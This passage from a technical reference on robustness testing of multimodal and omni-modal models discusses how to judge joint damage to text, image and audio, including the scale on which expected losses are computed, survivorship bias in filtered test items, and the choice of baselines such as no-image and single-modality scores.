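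TMDC's weighted F1 score on clean images is 38.8%, ten points below its accuracy, which suggests that the model gives most posts the same common label, as Self-MM did in the *Senti-iFusion* tests. The effective floor for accuracy is then the share of posts with the most common label, not the 33% that guessing evenly among three labels would give.

The same problem arises when comparing easy and hard questions. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about degraded video, averages the results of 23 models on twelve kinds of damage. Of its three question levels, the one where accuracy drops least for all twelve has low accuracy on clean video, which may leave less room for a decline.

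This can distort a whole heat map, as in Zhu and colleagues' grid for QA-MoE. The contrast is positive in 41 of the grid's 49 joint cells and reaches +18.2. The starred cell, their example of a compound defect, has a contrast of −0.1, so its loss nearly equals the sum of the two separate losses. The most negative contrast is −2.1, with a standard error of about 3.7.

In the harshest cell (λ = 0.7, η = 70%), adding the two separate losses predicts an accuracy of 12.1%, which is below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. The actual accuracy is 26.9%, which gives a contrast of +14.8 points. This is not a sign of robustness, because the below-chance prediction raises the contrast, as does the overlap between this grid's two axes for text.

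Testers can compare the additive expectation with the model's accuracy on empty inputs. If the expectation is lower, the contrast is positive almost by construction, and testers should leave the cell out of any claim about interaction.

### Points, shares and odds

So far we have assumed that losses should add up in percentage points. Other assumptions are just as reasonable, and they can reverse the conclusion about whether the joint loss is larger or smaller than expected. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, illustrate this with a study of lung cancer. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, those who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk, those exposed only to asbestos 10.2 times, and those with both exposures 43.1 times. Adding the extra risks gives an expected figure of 30.9, and the observed 43.1 is higher, though not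 significantly. Multiplying the risks gives 221.3, and the observed figure is significantly lower.

The GIML results on CREMA-D raise the same problem. Masking half the values lowers accuracy from 73.94% to 67.80% with both modalities, and from 55.57% to 50.24% with sound only. In points, masking lowers accuracy less when the pictures are missing, with a contrast of +0.81. But as a share of its unmasked accuracy, the model keeps 91.7% with both inputs and only 90.4% with sound alone, so by that measure the joint loss is worse than the separate losses would predict.

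The table compares five ways to predict the joint accuracy from the other three cells.

| Expectation | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy of 50.24% is |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worse fault counts | 55.6% | worse by 5.3 points |
| Noise keeps the same share of correct answers | 51.0% | worse by 0.7 |
| Losses add up in points | 49.4% | milder by 0.8 |
| Noise multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor | 48.1% | milder by 2.1 |
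| Noise multiplies the number of errors by the same factor | 45.1% | milder by 5.1 |

The additive and proportional predictions differ by 1.5 points, well within this cell's sampling error, so the result doesn't establish either conclusion. Even with more data, the two predictions would still differ. Walter and Belo note that if there is no interaction on one scale, there is one on another.

With the additive expectation, an operator can calculate how many extra errors per 100 clips to plan for, beyond those that the separate tests predict. If a hospital sends every doubtful case to a doctor, this number determines the doctor's workload. Berrington de González and Cox make the same argument for public health, where a difference in probability converts directly into a number of people.

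Under the proportional expectation, noise spoils the same share of the model's otherwise correct answers whether or not an input is missing. This suits comparisons between a strong full model and a weak single-input one, since a 5-point loss is more serious at 50% accuracy than at 90%. The tester has to decide whether to subtract chance accuracy first, as in the retained share used earlier for calibrating noise. The same rule predicts 51.0% when applied to correct answers but 45.1% when applied to errors, as the second and last rows of the table show.

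The log-odds expectation assumes that noise multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor whether or not an input is missing. Halving the odds lowers accuracy from 98% to about 96%, but from 50% to 33%. This scale suits comparisons near 100%, where a loss of a few points can mean that errors have doubled. Its predictions stay between 0% and 100%, but they can fall below chance. Interactions in a logistic regression are measured on this scale by default, so a tester who reports the interaction term has chosen log-odds, perhaps without noticing.

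Ecologists who study organisms exposed to two stresses, such as warming and salt, have long faced the same choice. In *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025) connect each expectation to an assumption about which individuals are vulnerable. Applied to clips, the additive expectation assumes that noise and missing inputs spoil different clips. The proportional expectation assumes that a clip's vulnerability to one fault is independent of its vulnerability to the other. Counting only the worse fault assumes that both spoil the same clips. Clips with mumbled speech and a half-turned face are probably hard under any fault, so some overlap is likely, and overlap alone makes the joint loss smaller than the sum.

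*Modality Fault Lines* includes the loss from the worse fault alone among its comparisons. The joint loss can easily exceed this baseline, because two faults whose losses add up always do more damage than either alone. Exceeding it shows that the second fault adds to the loss, but not that the two faults make each other worse.

The choice of expectation often determines whether a joint effect looks worse or milder than predicted. Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, re-analysed 121 experiments on animals and plants. In 54% of them, the joint effect lay between the lowest and highest of five common expectations. Pimentel and colleagues recommend choosing the expectation in advance, for stated reasons, and then directly calculating the deviation from it and the uncertainty of that deviation. For a grid, a bootstrap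 provides the uncertainty. The program draws clips at random with replacement, keeping each clip's four results together, and recalculates the deviation. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. If the clips come from a limited number of speakers, it should draw speakers instead of clips.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if transforming the scale makes the effects additive. Whenever each fault lowers accuracy both with and without the other, such a transformation exists for that cell, so whether the joint loss is "worse than the sum" always depends on the scale. No transformation can remove a reversal, where a change that lowers accuracy in one condition raises it in another, because rescaling can't change the direction of either effect. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes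 the same point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

In Meng and Wei's Gaussian test, removing the sound from clean CREMA-D clips lowers TMDC's accuracy by 20.2 points and GIML's by 12.4. When both modalities are noisy, the effect appears to reverse, and removing the sound raises TMDC's accuracy by 7.7 points and GIML's by 8.3, about three standard errors in each case. The oddities in those results are a reason to repeat the test before relying on it. If the reversal holds up, switching the microphone off would improve either model's accuracy once the sound becomes that noisy.

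## Joint damage to text, vision and audio in omni-modal language models

The contrasts calculated so far come mostly from fairly small models, each trained for one task. An omni-modal language model is a general-purpose model that takes text, pictures or video, and sound in a single request. *Modality Fault Lines*, published in August 2026, tests 14 such models with a protocol called SCEVAL (Structure-Corruption Evaluation), which damages one, two or all three inputs.

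SCEVAL's grid crosses damage to one modality with damage to another, rather than noise with missing rate, and every modality is present in every joint cell. Its results therefore can't fill in a noise-by-missing-rate grid, but they show how two faults combine in large models and how easily a reader can misinterpret the combined effect.

### What SCEVAL damages

The test set has 273 multiple-choice questions from three English-language collections, each with four options. 100 questions are about social situations on video, 96 are about video clips with natural sound, and 77 are about still images with sound. For a video, each model receives the soundtrack and up to eight frames, one per second.

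Of the 14 damage operators, four act on text (deleting words, shuffling them, adding typing errors, breaking up sentences), seven on the picture (including noise, blur and occlusion), and three on the sound (muting part of it, cutting part of it out, distorting it). Each operator has severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70, but these numbers have no common unit. For word deletion and muting, 70 is a percentage. For visual noise, it means a standard deviation of 90, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and for shuffling, it means a window setting of 8. When the damage is random, the published accuracy is averaged over up to three draws.

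The text operators in SCEVAL change only the question and leave the answer options intact. Damaged text therefore obscures what the model is being asked, rather than corrupting evidence such as a transcript. At severity 70, for example, "What is the woman holding when the dog barks?" could shrink to "the woman barks", and the model would have to guess the question.

All 14 models took the single-damage tests. At severity 70, visual noise lowers accuracy by 11.4 points on average, word deletion by 11.3, shuffling by 11.2, muting by 7.5 and cutting by 7.2. The other nine operators do less harm. Four of the models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5) also took 29 joint-damage tests, of which 18 damage two modalities and 11 all three. Most of these tests combine two or all three of word deletion, visual noise and muting.

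### Clean accuracy, the worst single damage and the sum

The researchers judge a joint cell mainly by two measures. The first is the drop in accuracy from clean inputs, which this reference calls the joint loss. The second is the accuracy under the worst single kind of damage minus the accuracy in the joint cell, which is positive when the combination is worse than any one kind of damage. An appendix also compares the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses.

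The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Q) and Gemini 3 Flash (F). The single-damage tests are in the top row and left column.

| Picture | Question intact | 30% of words deleted | 70% of words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Q: 73.63, F: 80.95 | Q: 72.21, F: 71.98 | Q: 64.10, F: 67.40 |
| Noise at 30 | Q: 72.32, F: 74.53 | Q: 67.96, F: 71.55 | Q: 70.37, F: 72.50 |
| Noise at 70 | Q: 70.37, F: 67.79 | Q: 63.01, F: 70.14 | Q: 65.88, F: 71.43 |

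With 30% of the words deleted and noise at 70, Qwen's accuracy is 63.0%, 10.6 points below clean. Word deletion alone lowers accuracy by 1.4 points and noise alone by 3.3, so the additive expectation is 69.0% and the interaction contrast is −5.9. By the second measure, this cell is only 1.1 points worse than the worst single damage, because the researchers compare all of a model's joint cells with its lowest single-damage accuracy at any severity. For Qwen, that baseline is 64.10%, its accuracy with 70% of the words deleted. Compared with noise alone, the worse of the two faults in this cell, accuracy is 7.4 points lower.

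With the published baseline, 3 of the 116 joint results are lower than the result under the worst single damage, all of them for Qwen. When each joint result is instead compared with the worst of the single damages it combines, the count rises from 3 to 9 of 29 for Qwen and from 0 to 1 for Gemini 3 Flash. Most joint results are still no lower than the worst single result, so their losses are smaller than the sum of the losses from the separate damages.

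### Non-additive, but usually milder than the sum

The next table gives the average interaction contrast for each model and combination, in percentage points. For three kinds of damage, the additive expectation is clean accuracy minus the three separate losses.

| Model | Text and vision | Text and audio | Vision and audio | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +7.51 | +6.77 | +8.72 | +10.73 |
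| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.50 | +12.78 | +12.36 | +22.62 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | +0.94 | +5.79 | +5.46 | +2.58 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | +5.46 | +6.00 | +8.65 | +11.63 |

All 16 averages in SCEVAL are positive, as are 71 of the 80 cells behind them. A positive contrast means that the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, whereas in compound failure it would be larger. The main text of *Modality Fault Lines* calls the damage "structured, not additive". "Not additive" means only that the contrast isn't zero, but a reader could easily take it to mean that faults make each other worse.

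A joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses can still be serious. The four models lose between 6.8 and 9.8 points on average when text and vision are damaged together. In a separate test of the models' stated confidence, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% on clean inputs to 32% under the strongest damage to all three inputs.

The averages also combine cells of opposite sign. Qwen's +0.94 for text and vision is the mean of −2.9, −5.9, +7.6 and +5.0. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses in all six of its standard cells with 30% word deletion and visual noise, with or without muted sound, and smaller in all six with 70% deletion. None of the negative values is convincing alone, because the standard error of a contrast is about 5.5 points with 273 questions and independent samples.

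The researchers compare the same questions across cells, using a bootstrap with 1,000 redraws and McNemar's test, which counts only the questions answered correctly in one cell and incorrectly in the other. Five of the 16 average contrasts are not significant at the 5% level, three of them for Qwen. However, the published intervals for the study's four headline comparisons all extend exactly 1.00 point either way. Bootstrap intervals for different models and comparisons are very unlikely to match like this. One of the intervals also includes zero, although the test beside it gives p = 0.012. I would not rely on these intervals until someone recalculates them from the answers to each question.

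The contrasts may be positive partly because the text damage affects the question. If the deleted words specified what to look for, a clear picture can't help much, so adding noise to it does little further harm. This is the synergy case from the previous section. The contrast also depends on the model, as it does for robots. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* estimates that several pairs of visual faults are far from additive for OpenVLA but closer to additive for π₀.₅, another robot model.

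### An additive rule for text that serves as evidence

Text that supplies evidence may combine with an image differently. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four models a passage and an image that supported different answers to the same question. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the passage's words, blurred the image at six levels, and tested all 36 combinations. Words replaced at one level stayed replaced at every higher level.

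The outcome was the model's preference, expressed as the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer. Barua and colleagues predicted it with

preference = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

where π₀ is the preference with neither input, e_T is the shift that the passage causes alone, e_V is the shift that the image causes alone, and the two β weights are constants for each model and dataset. They fitted the weights on the 11 cells in which at most one input was damaged, then predicted the 25 joint cells for new examples. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for the fourth. Adding a term for the product of e_T and e_V improved this by at most 0.1 percentage points.

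Under this rule, the interaction contrast on the log-odds scale is zero, because word damage changes only e_T and blur changes only e_V. The edges of the grid are therefore enough to predict its interior. But Barua and colleagues measured which input a model follows, not whether its answer is correct. If the same rule applied to accuracy, the interaction in percentage points could be large. Suppose the passage and picture both support the correct one of two answers, and each adds 2 to the log-odds. Accuracy is about 98% with both, 88% if damage wipes out one, and 50% if it wipes out both. Losing either one lowers accuracy by about 10 points, while losing both lowers it by about 48.

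This is an extrapolation, since their examples always put the two inputs in conflict, but it suggests that SCEVAL's mild losses under joint damage may not occur in a system whose text is a transcript or a medical note.

### Cells where more damage gives higher accuracy

With visual noise at 70, all 14 models do worse when 30% of the question's words are missing than when 70% are. The gap ranges from 0.5 to 3.6 points and averages 2.0. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, and the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same questions. The gap also appears when the models write short answers instead of choosing an option. On the short-answer questions whose original answer was still valid, scores fell 12.3 points with the lighter deletion and 9.8 with the heavier one.

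The researchers describe this lightly damaged question with a very noisy picture as the worst combination of damage for all four models tested on the full set. Their results support this only for Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniCPM-o 4.5, accuracy is lowest with 70% of the words deleted, heavy visual noise and some muting.

Their tentative explanation is that a visibly broken question changes how the model relies on what remains of the picture. If a heavily damaged question makes a model rely more on the picture, the shift should help most when the picture is clean. But with a clean picture, going from 30% to 70% deletion lowers Qwen's accuracy by 8.1 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 4.6. With noise at 30, accuracy is again higher under the heavier deletion for all four models. The effect of heavier deletion therefore reverses once the picture is noisy, and no change of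 scale can remove such a reversal. The random draws may also have deleted more important words at 30% than at 70%, a possibility that the nested damage used by Barua and colleagues would rule out.

Qwen's lowest accuracy among the four text-vision cells is 63.0%, but it scores 65.9% in the most heavily damaged cell. A tester who assumed that accuracy always falls with damage would run only that cell and report 65.9% as the worst case. Testing only equal severities, 30 with 30 and 70 with 70, would also miss the low point. SCEVAL's standard joint cells have only two levels per modality, so they can't locate the turning point. An extended set of 46 cells would narrow its location by adding deletions of 10% and 50% under the same heavy noise.

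A larger oddity appears when noise is added to a shuffled question. The table gives accuracies at severity 70.

| Model | Shuffled question, clean picture | Shuffled question, noisy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.54 | 83.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.33 | 73.86 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 65.20 | 72.69 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 61.38 | 72.58 |

Noise appears to help every model, by 3.5 to 11.2 points. The largest of these gains are probably not due to chance. Some gains are normal, because an answer that was wrong on the clean input can only improve. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger image damage moves some wrong predictions towards the right answer, though it does more harm to answers that had been right. The paper interprets the improvement as fluctuation, not real correction. Such fluctuation can reduce a fall in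 accuracy, but it doesn't readily explain a net rise of 11 points.

The joint and single tests may therefore differ in something other than the added noise. The published figures also appear inconsistent elsewhere. In the summary for all 14 models, Gemini 3 Flash averages 72.27% over four three-way cells, but the lowest of its 11 individual three-way accuracies is 72.81%. Any mismatch between the joint and single tests would directly affect the contrasts, so the sizes of the positive contrasts are less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

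### Questions that survive the filter

The study also removed many damaged items before calculating accuracy. Annotators judged 19,944 damaged pictures and soundtracks and rejected those that people could no longer interpret. They kept 95.6% at severity 10, 87.1% at 30, 75.3% at 50 and 63.9% at 70. Most of the rejections came from four damage operators. At severity 70, annotators rejected 83% of the occluded pictures, 56% of the muted soundtracks, 52% of the darkened pictures and 48% of the soundtracks with a part cut out. They rejected only 2% of the items with added noise. The study did not filter text this way.

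Rejecting questions that damage makes unanswerable causes survivorship bias, because the remaining questions may be easier than the full test set. Annotators reject a question if muting removes the only sentence that answers it, but keep one about a dog that barks throughout the clip. Damage can then seem to improve accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model gets 90% right on 60 easy questions and 60% on 40 hard ones, or 78% overall. If damage lowers both figures by 5 points but annotators reject all the hard questions, the published accuracy is 85%, an apparent gain of 7 points.

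To avoid this, a tester can calculate clean accuracy on only the questions that remain in the damaged cell. The SCEVAL researchers list this paired drop as an intended comparison, but they calculate the drops in their main results from clean accuracy on all 273 questions. They warn that results for the four heavily filtered operators are conservative and limit claims that damage improves a model to the other six picture and sound operators.

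Selection can explain some of the apparent gains. Qwen scores 78.1% with both visual noise and muting at 30, against 73.6% on clean inputs, but annotators had rejected 19% of the soundtracks with that level of muting. If the damage did not lower accuracy on the remaining questions, selection would explain the whole gain if clean accuracy on the rejected questions were about 54%, which is possible.

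But the same selection should also raise Qwen's accuracy when only the sound is muted, which is 71.9%. Adding noise to the picture as well seems to raise accuracy by six points, although annotators rejected almost no pictures for noise. If selection raises accuracy equally in the muted and joint cells, it also cancels out of the interaction contrast. So survivorship can explain why joint accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, but it can explain the positive contrasts only if the joint cells lost more of their hard questions than the single-damage cells did. The retention rates for individual operators don't establish whether this happened.

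Damage can also make a question unanswerable even when the picture or sound can still be interpreted. When people were tested, their accuracy fell from 96.7% on clean inputs to 80.4% under the strongest text-vision damage, more than the models' 10-point drop. The researchers then kept only the items that were still answerable and whose original answer still held. On those items, people's accuracy fell by 3.2 points and the models' fell by 12.0. The 8.8-point difference is a better estimate of the models' own weakness than the raw drop, although it applies only to the items that passed this second filter.

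### Damaged inputs compared with removed ones

SCEVAL includes controls that remove one modality entirely, so it can directly test whether a damaged input does more harm than a missing one. For each modality, it subtracts the accuracy with damage from the accuracy with removal, so a positive result means that damage is worse. SCEVAL reports average differences across 14 models of −4.3 points for text, +1.9 for vision and +2.7 for audio. On average, damaging the visual or audio input therefore lowers accuracy more than removing it, while damaging text lowers accuracy less than removing it.

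The published accuracies don't match the reported result for vision. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 70.98% with blank frames in place of the picture. The reported difference of +1.18 implies an accuracy of 69.80% with a damaged picture, but the lowest published accuracy for any visual damage at severity 70 is 73.57%. The next table compares removal with the most harmful operator at that severity.

| Model | Picture removed | Worst picture damage | Sound removed | Worst sound damage |
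|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.98 | 73.57 | 78.49 | 78.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.01 | 67.79 | 74.59 | 73.24 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 58.11 | 70.37 | 70.01 | 69.72 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 64.47 | 65.41 | 70.04 | 65.58 |

The worst visual damage does more harm than removing the picture in only five of the 14 models, and in one of those the difference is just 0.01 points. On average, removing the picture lowers scores by 1.2 points more than the worst damage does. The evidence that damage is worse than removal is stronger for sound, where it holds for 12 of the 14 models and the average difference over all 14 is 2.4 points. Picking the worst operator after seeing the results makes damage look more harmful relative to removal in both comparisons, while survivorship has the opposite effect.

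The result for sound is harder to interpret than it looks, because the "removed" soundtrack is a silent track of the same length, which is the same input that muting 100% of the sound would produce. Where muting 70% lowers accuracy more than silence does, accuracy must rise again somewhere between 70% and 100%, as it does with word deletion under visual noise. A short remaining piece of sound could be misleading, much as partly corrupted RFID signals were in Xia and colleagues' sensing tests. The text conditions are not directly comparable, because the no-text control keeps the question, while SCEVAL damages the question itself.

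An input can also be undamaged but have the wrong content. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with text, video and sound that all show the same thing, such as a barking dog, and replaces any combination of them with material about something else. People could identify the subject from any one modality 93% to 95% of the time. Across ten models, replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average and replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1, while replacing the sound had little effect. A fluent description of the wrong animal shows no sign of a fault, unlike a question with most of its words missing. Al Nazi and colleagues didn't test the models with the text removed, so it's unclear how much of the 19.5-point drop comes from losing the right description and how much from following the wrong one.

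## Choosing the baselines for each cell

The accuracy in a grid cell, like the drop that Al Nazi and colleagues measured, is hard to interpret without the right comparison. QA-MoE scores 44.61% at λ = 0.3 and η = 20%, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the voice and face still help at that level of damage, or whether a simpler model would do as well. Each claim about a cell needs its own baseline, run on the same clips with the same masks and noise.

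| Baseline in the same cell | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| A constant answer, such as the most common label | It gets some information from its inputs |
| The best single-modality model under the same noise | Using several modalities is worthwhile here |
| A simple fusion model, tuned with equal care | The extra complexity pays |
| A rival design with the same degradation training | The design helps, and not only the training data |
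| A model trained for this cell alone | One general model can replace a specialist |

### Scores without the input

The lowest baseline gives every clip the same answer. The best constant answer is the most common label for accuracy and the median label for mean absolute error. Any constant answer has an AUROC of 0.5, and a speech recogniser that writes nothing has a word error rate of 100%.

Choosing a baseline for F1 takes more care. If a share p of the items is positive, a program that always answers "positive" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 66.7% when the two classes are equally common. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* reports F1 scores between 66.9 and 69.5 for nine models that use text and image to label memes as hateful or harmless. If half the memes are hateful and the F1 is for that class, the best model is less than 3 points ahead of a program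 that calls everything hateful. If the F1 is instead averaged over both classes, that program scores 33.3 and all nine models are far ahead. Reporting the program's score next to the results would make clear how much better the models are.

The constant baseline matters most at high missing rates. If three modalities are each missing independently with a probability of 70%, 34% of the clips have no input at all. Guessing evenly among seven classes would be right on about 14% of those clips. If a model gives the most common label instead and is right on 25% of them, its accuracy in that cell rises by 3.7 points, even though it makes no better use of its inputs.

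When the picture is missing but the question remains, a constant prediction is too weak a baseline, because the question's wording may give the answer away. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six image and video benchmarks, once normally and once without the pictures. The prompt did not mention that the pictures were missing. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

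These percentages are ratios of the two accuracies, so they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 50% without them on four-option questions. The ratio is 71%, but it falls to 56% after subtracting the 25% expected from chance from both scores. Asadi and colleagues also point out that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Guessing alone can produce this result too. For example, a model that scores 45% with images on four-option questions could get 25 points from chance and 20 from the images.

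The prompt also changes the result. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports that GPT-5.1 did worse in nearly all benchmark categories when researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out silently. A tester who measures the floor only with a "please guess" prompt will therefore overestimate what the pictures contribute. Running both versions and using the higher score is safer.

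Even the higher score may be too low, since these models weren't trained to answer without images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. If a model scores below this baseline, its benchmark score is not evidence that it uses the X-rays, though it may still use them.

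The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. According to The Decoder, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions on three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. On one benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

The filter leaves a biased sample because it removes questions the model guessed correctly by luck as well as those it could answer without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score 0% on the remaining questions, well below chance. Keeping only a quarter of the questions also doubles the standard error of every cell. For a grid, keeping all the questions and reporting each cell's accuracy minus the no-image accuracy makes more sense. The researchers also recommend this difference as a metric.

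### One modality under the same noise

A multimodal model should at least beat the best model that uses only one of the inputs still available. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* shows how often multimodal models fall short of this baseline when an input is missing. The researchers trained nine designs, from plain concatenation to the vision-language model BLIP-2, on three two-class tasks: detecting hateful memes, judging whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence (SNLI-VE), and classifying chest X-rays with their written reports (IU-XRay). For each of the 27 combinations of design and task, they tested the model with both text and image, then with the image missing from every example, and also trained a text-only version of the same design.

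Removing the image lowered F1 by an average of 4.74 points (0.08 to 20.29) from the same model's score with both inputs. This drop includes whatever the image contributed to that score. The image added little, since text-only models trail the full models with both inputs by just 1.43 points on average. With the image missing, the full models do worse than the text-only models in all 27 settings, by an average of 3.31 points (0.03 to 15.50).

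About 70% of the average drop was therefore avoidable. The text still contained the information, but the model trained on both inputs failed to use it. In the worst case, a fusion model whose text and image branches attend to each other fell from 86.64 to 66.35 on SNLI-VE, while its text-only version scored 81.85.

Most of the average comes from one dataset. On SNLI-VE, the gap to the text-only model averages 6.9 points, against 1.5 on the other two, and the median over all settings is 1.4. IU-XRay has only 366 test examples, which gives an accuracy near 80% a standard error of about two points. Since nine designs share those examples, their agreement on a small gap is weak evidence. (SNLI-VE has a weakness of its own. A model that sees only the sentence shouldn't be able to tell whether an unseen picture supports it, yet the text-only models score up to 82. The researchers acknowledge concerns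 about giveaway wording and report the same pattern on datasets without that problem.)

None of the 27 settings contains noise. In a joint cell, the text-only model must be tested on the same damaged text as the multimodal model, and it must also have had the same training on damaged text. Otherwise the multimodal model may score higher only because it was trained on such text.

Random missing inputs create another complication, because a words-only model has nothing to work with when the words are missing. A fairer baseline switches to the best single-modality model for whatever has arrived. In an invented two-way task, a words-only model scores 80%, a voice-only model 60%, and a guess 50%. At η = 20%, the words-only model with guesses in the gaps scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. The switching baseline scores

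0.8 × 80 + 0.16 × 60 + 0.04 × 50 = 75.6%

A fusion model with 75% accuracy would beat the first baseline and lose to the second. The switching baseline needs no new test runs, because the subset formula gives the weights and the tester has already measured each single-modality model at every noise level.

### Noisy sound with damaged video

Speech recognition lets us test the single-modality baseline directly when both inputs are damaged, because a recogniser can use the sound, the speaker's lips, or both. In 2023, Hong and colleagues found that earlier audio-visual systems could do worse than audio-only ones when both streams were corrupted, and then introduced a recogniser called AV-RelScore.

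Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) provide newer figures in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They added sound noise at −10 to 10 dB to filmed English speech and hid the speaker behind an object in half of each video segment. Each system in the next table produces candidate transcripts, which a small language model uses to write a corrected one. The audio-only system takes its candidates from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. The fused system takes them from Auto-AVSR, which merges sound and lip features before it transcribes. DualHyp, the researchers' own system, gives the language model separate lists from Whisper and a lip-reading model, with labels that mark noisy stretches of each stream. The figures are word error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

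| Noise in the sound | Audio only | Fused features | DualHyp with noise labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babble (many voices) | 39.3 | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| Another speaker | 34.4 | 39.0 | 16.0 |
| Music | 11.5 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| Natural sounds | 13.2 | 18.1 | 8.2 |
| Average | 24.6 | 23.3 | 13.2 |

The fused system beats audio alone by 1.3 points on average, but only because of its large lead under babble. Under the other three kinds of noise, it loses to audio alone by 4.6 to 5.9 points. A tester who compared only the averages would conclude that adding video helps, even though it makes results worse under most of these noises.

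Whether the fused system beats audio alone also depends on how the video is damaged. With another speaker's voice at 0 dB, audio alone has an error rate of 23.9%. The fused system does slightly better when the video is blurred (23.5%) but worse when hands cover the mouth (26.6%), the picture is pixelated (29.1%) or an object blocks it (29.5%).

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fusion, because Auto-AVSR was trained on this dataset with babble noise and Whisper was not. That probably explains some of the fused system's lead under babble, and differences in training could also explain its losses elsewhere. In a better-matched test of DualHyp, Kim and colleagues gave the same language model candidates from only one stream, with the same kind of noise labels. The average error rate was 24.5% with audio candidates alone and 39.3% with lip-reading candidates alone, compared with 13.2%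 with both. The gain here comes from using two modalities, although having twice as many candidates may account for a little of it.

The result depends on the second input being usable. In a test on French with babble at 0 dB, the lip reader had an error rate of 81.7%. DualHyp, without the noise labels, had an error rate of 47.9%, slightly worse than Whisper alone at 46.8%. In Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, DualHyp beat Whisper by 2.3 to 5.1 points.

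All of these tests damage the video but never remove it. They cover a grid of noise against noise, like SCEVAL's, and don't show how DualHyp would perform without video.

### A simple fusion model

Beating every single-modality model shows that combining inputs helps, but a new fusion design also has to beat an ordinary way of combining them. Kim and colleagues include one such baseline, a 1997 program called ROVER that merges the two recognisers' transcripts by voting. Its error rate averages 22.0%, so the language model in DualHyp accounts for a further reduction of 8.8 points. ROVER also has a lower average error rate than the much more elaborate fused system.

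For classifiers, the most thorough comparison is *Fusion or Confusion?*, which reimplements 19 published fusion methods and tests them on nine datasets with 2 to 23 modalities. Its simple baseline, SimBaMM, gives each modality an encoder, projects the results to a common size, and passes them to a standard transformer that skips missing modalities. The paper tunes each method and uses the same encoders and data splits for all of them.

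They then estimated the probability that each method beats the baseline by more than one percentage point across datasets. The highest was 30%, for Coupled Mamba, which had a 67% probability of being practically equal to the baseline. Several methods were almost certainly worse than the baseline. SimBaMM itself does not reliably beat the best single modality, with a 53% probability of winning by more than a point and a 41% probability of losing by more than a point.

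The comparison across missing rates is much narrower. It covers three specialised methods (IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec) on one clinical dataset with laboratory values, chest X-rays and ECGs, and it includes no added noise. A rate of 15% means 15% of patients lack exactly one modality and another 15% lack two, which leaves 15% of all modality slots empty. None of the three methods reliably beat SimBaMM at any missing rate. This is a good reason to include a simple model such as SimBaMM in every missing-input test, but it doesn't show how the methods compare in cells that also contain noise.

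On the same dataset with complete inputs, IMDer took 203 seconds per pass through the training data and reached an AUROC of 0.617, while SimBaMM took 14.6 seconds and reached 0.655. Coupled Mamba was slightly better at 0.660 but took 253 seconds. When accuracies are this close, the choice of model may depend on training time.

A baseline is less useful when it is poorly tuned. Of the papers that proposed these methods, 82% reported single-modality results, but none met the survey's criteria for tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and the single-modality models got less tuning than the new methods. The researchers also re-examined AUG, a recent method that appeared to lead on CREMA-D. The original experiments used the test clips to choose the best version of the model and included the same actors in training and testing. With separate actors and consistent tuning,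 SimBaMM matched or exceeded AUG.

The comparison may favour SimBaMM because the search for good settings started from settings that suited it. The researchers checked this by tuning one method from scratch, which didn't materially change the result. They don't claim that complex designs are never useful, and their study leaves out models that rely on large-scale pretraining.

### The same training for the rival

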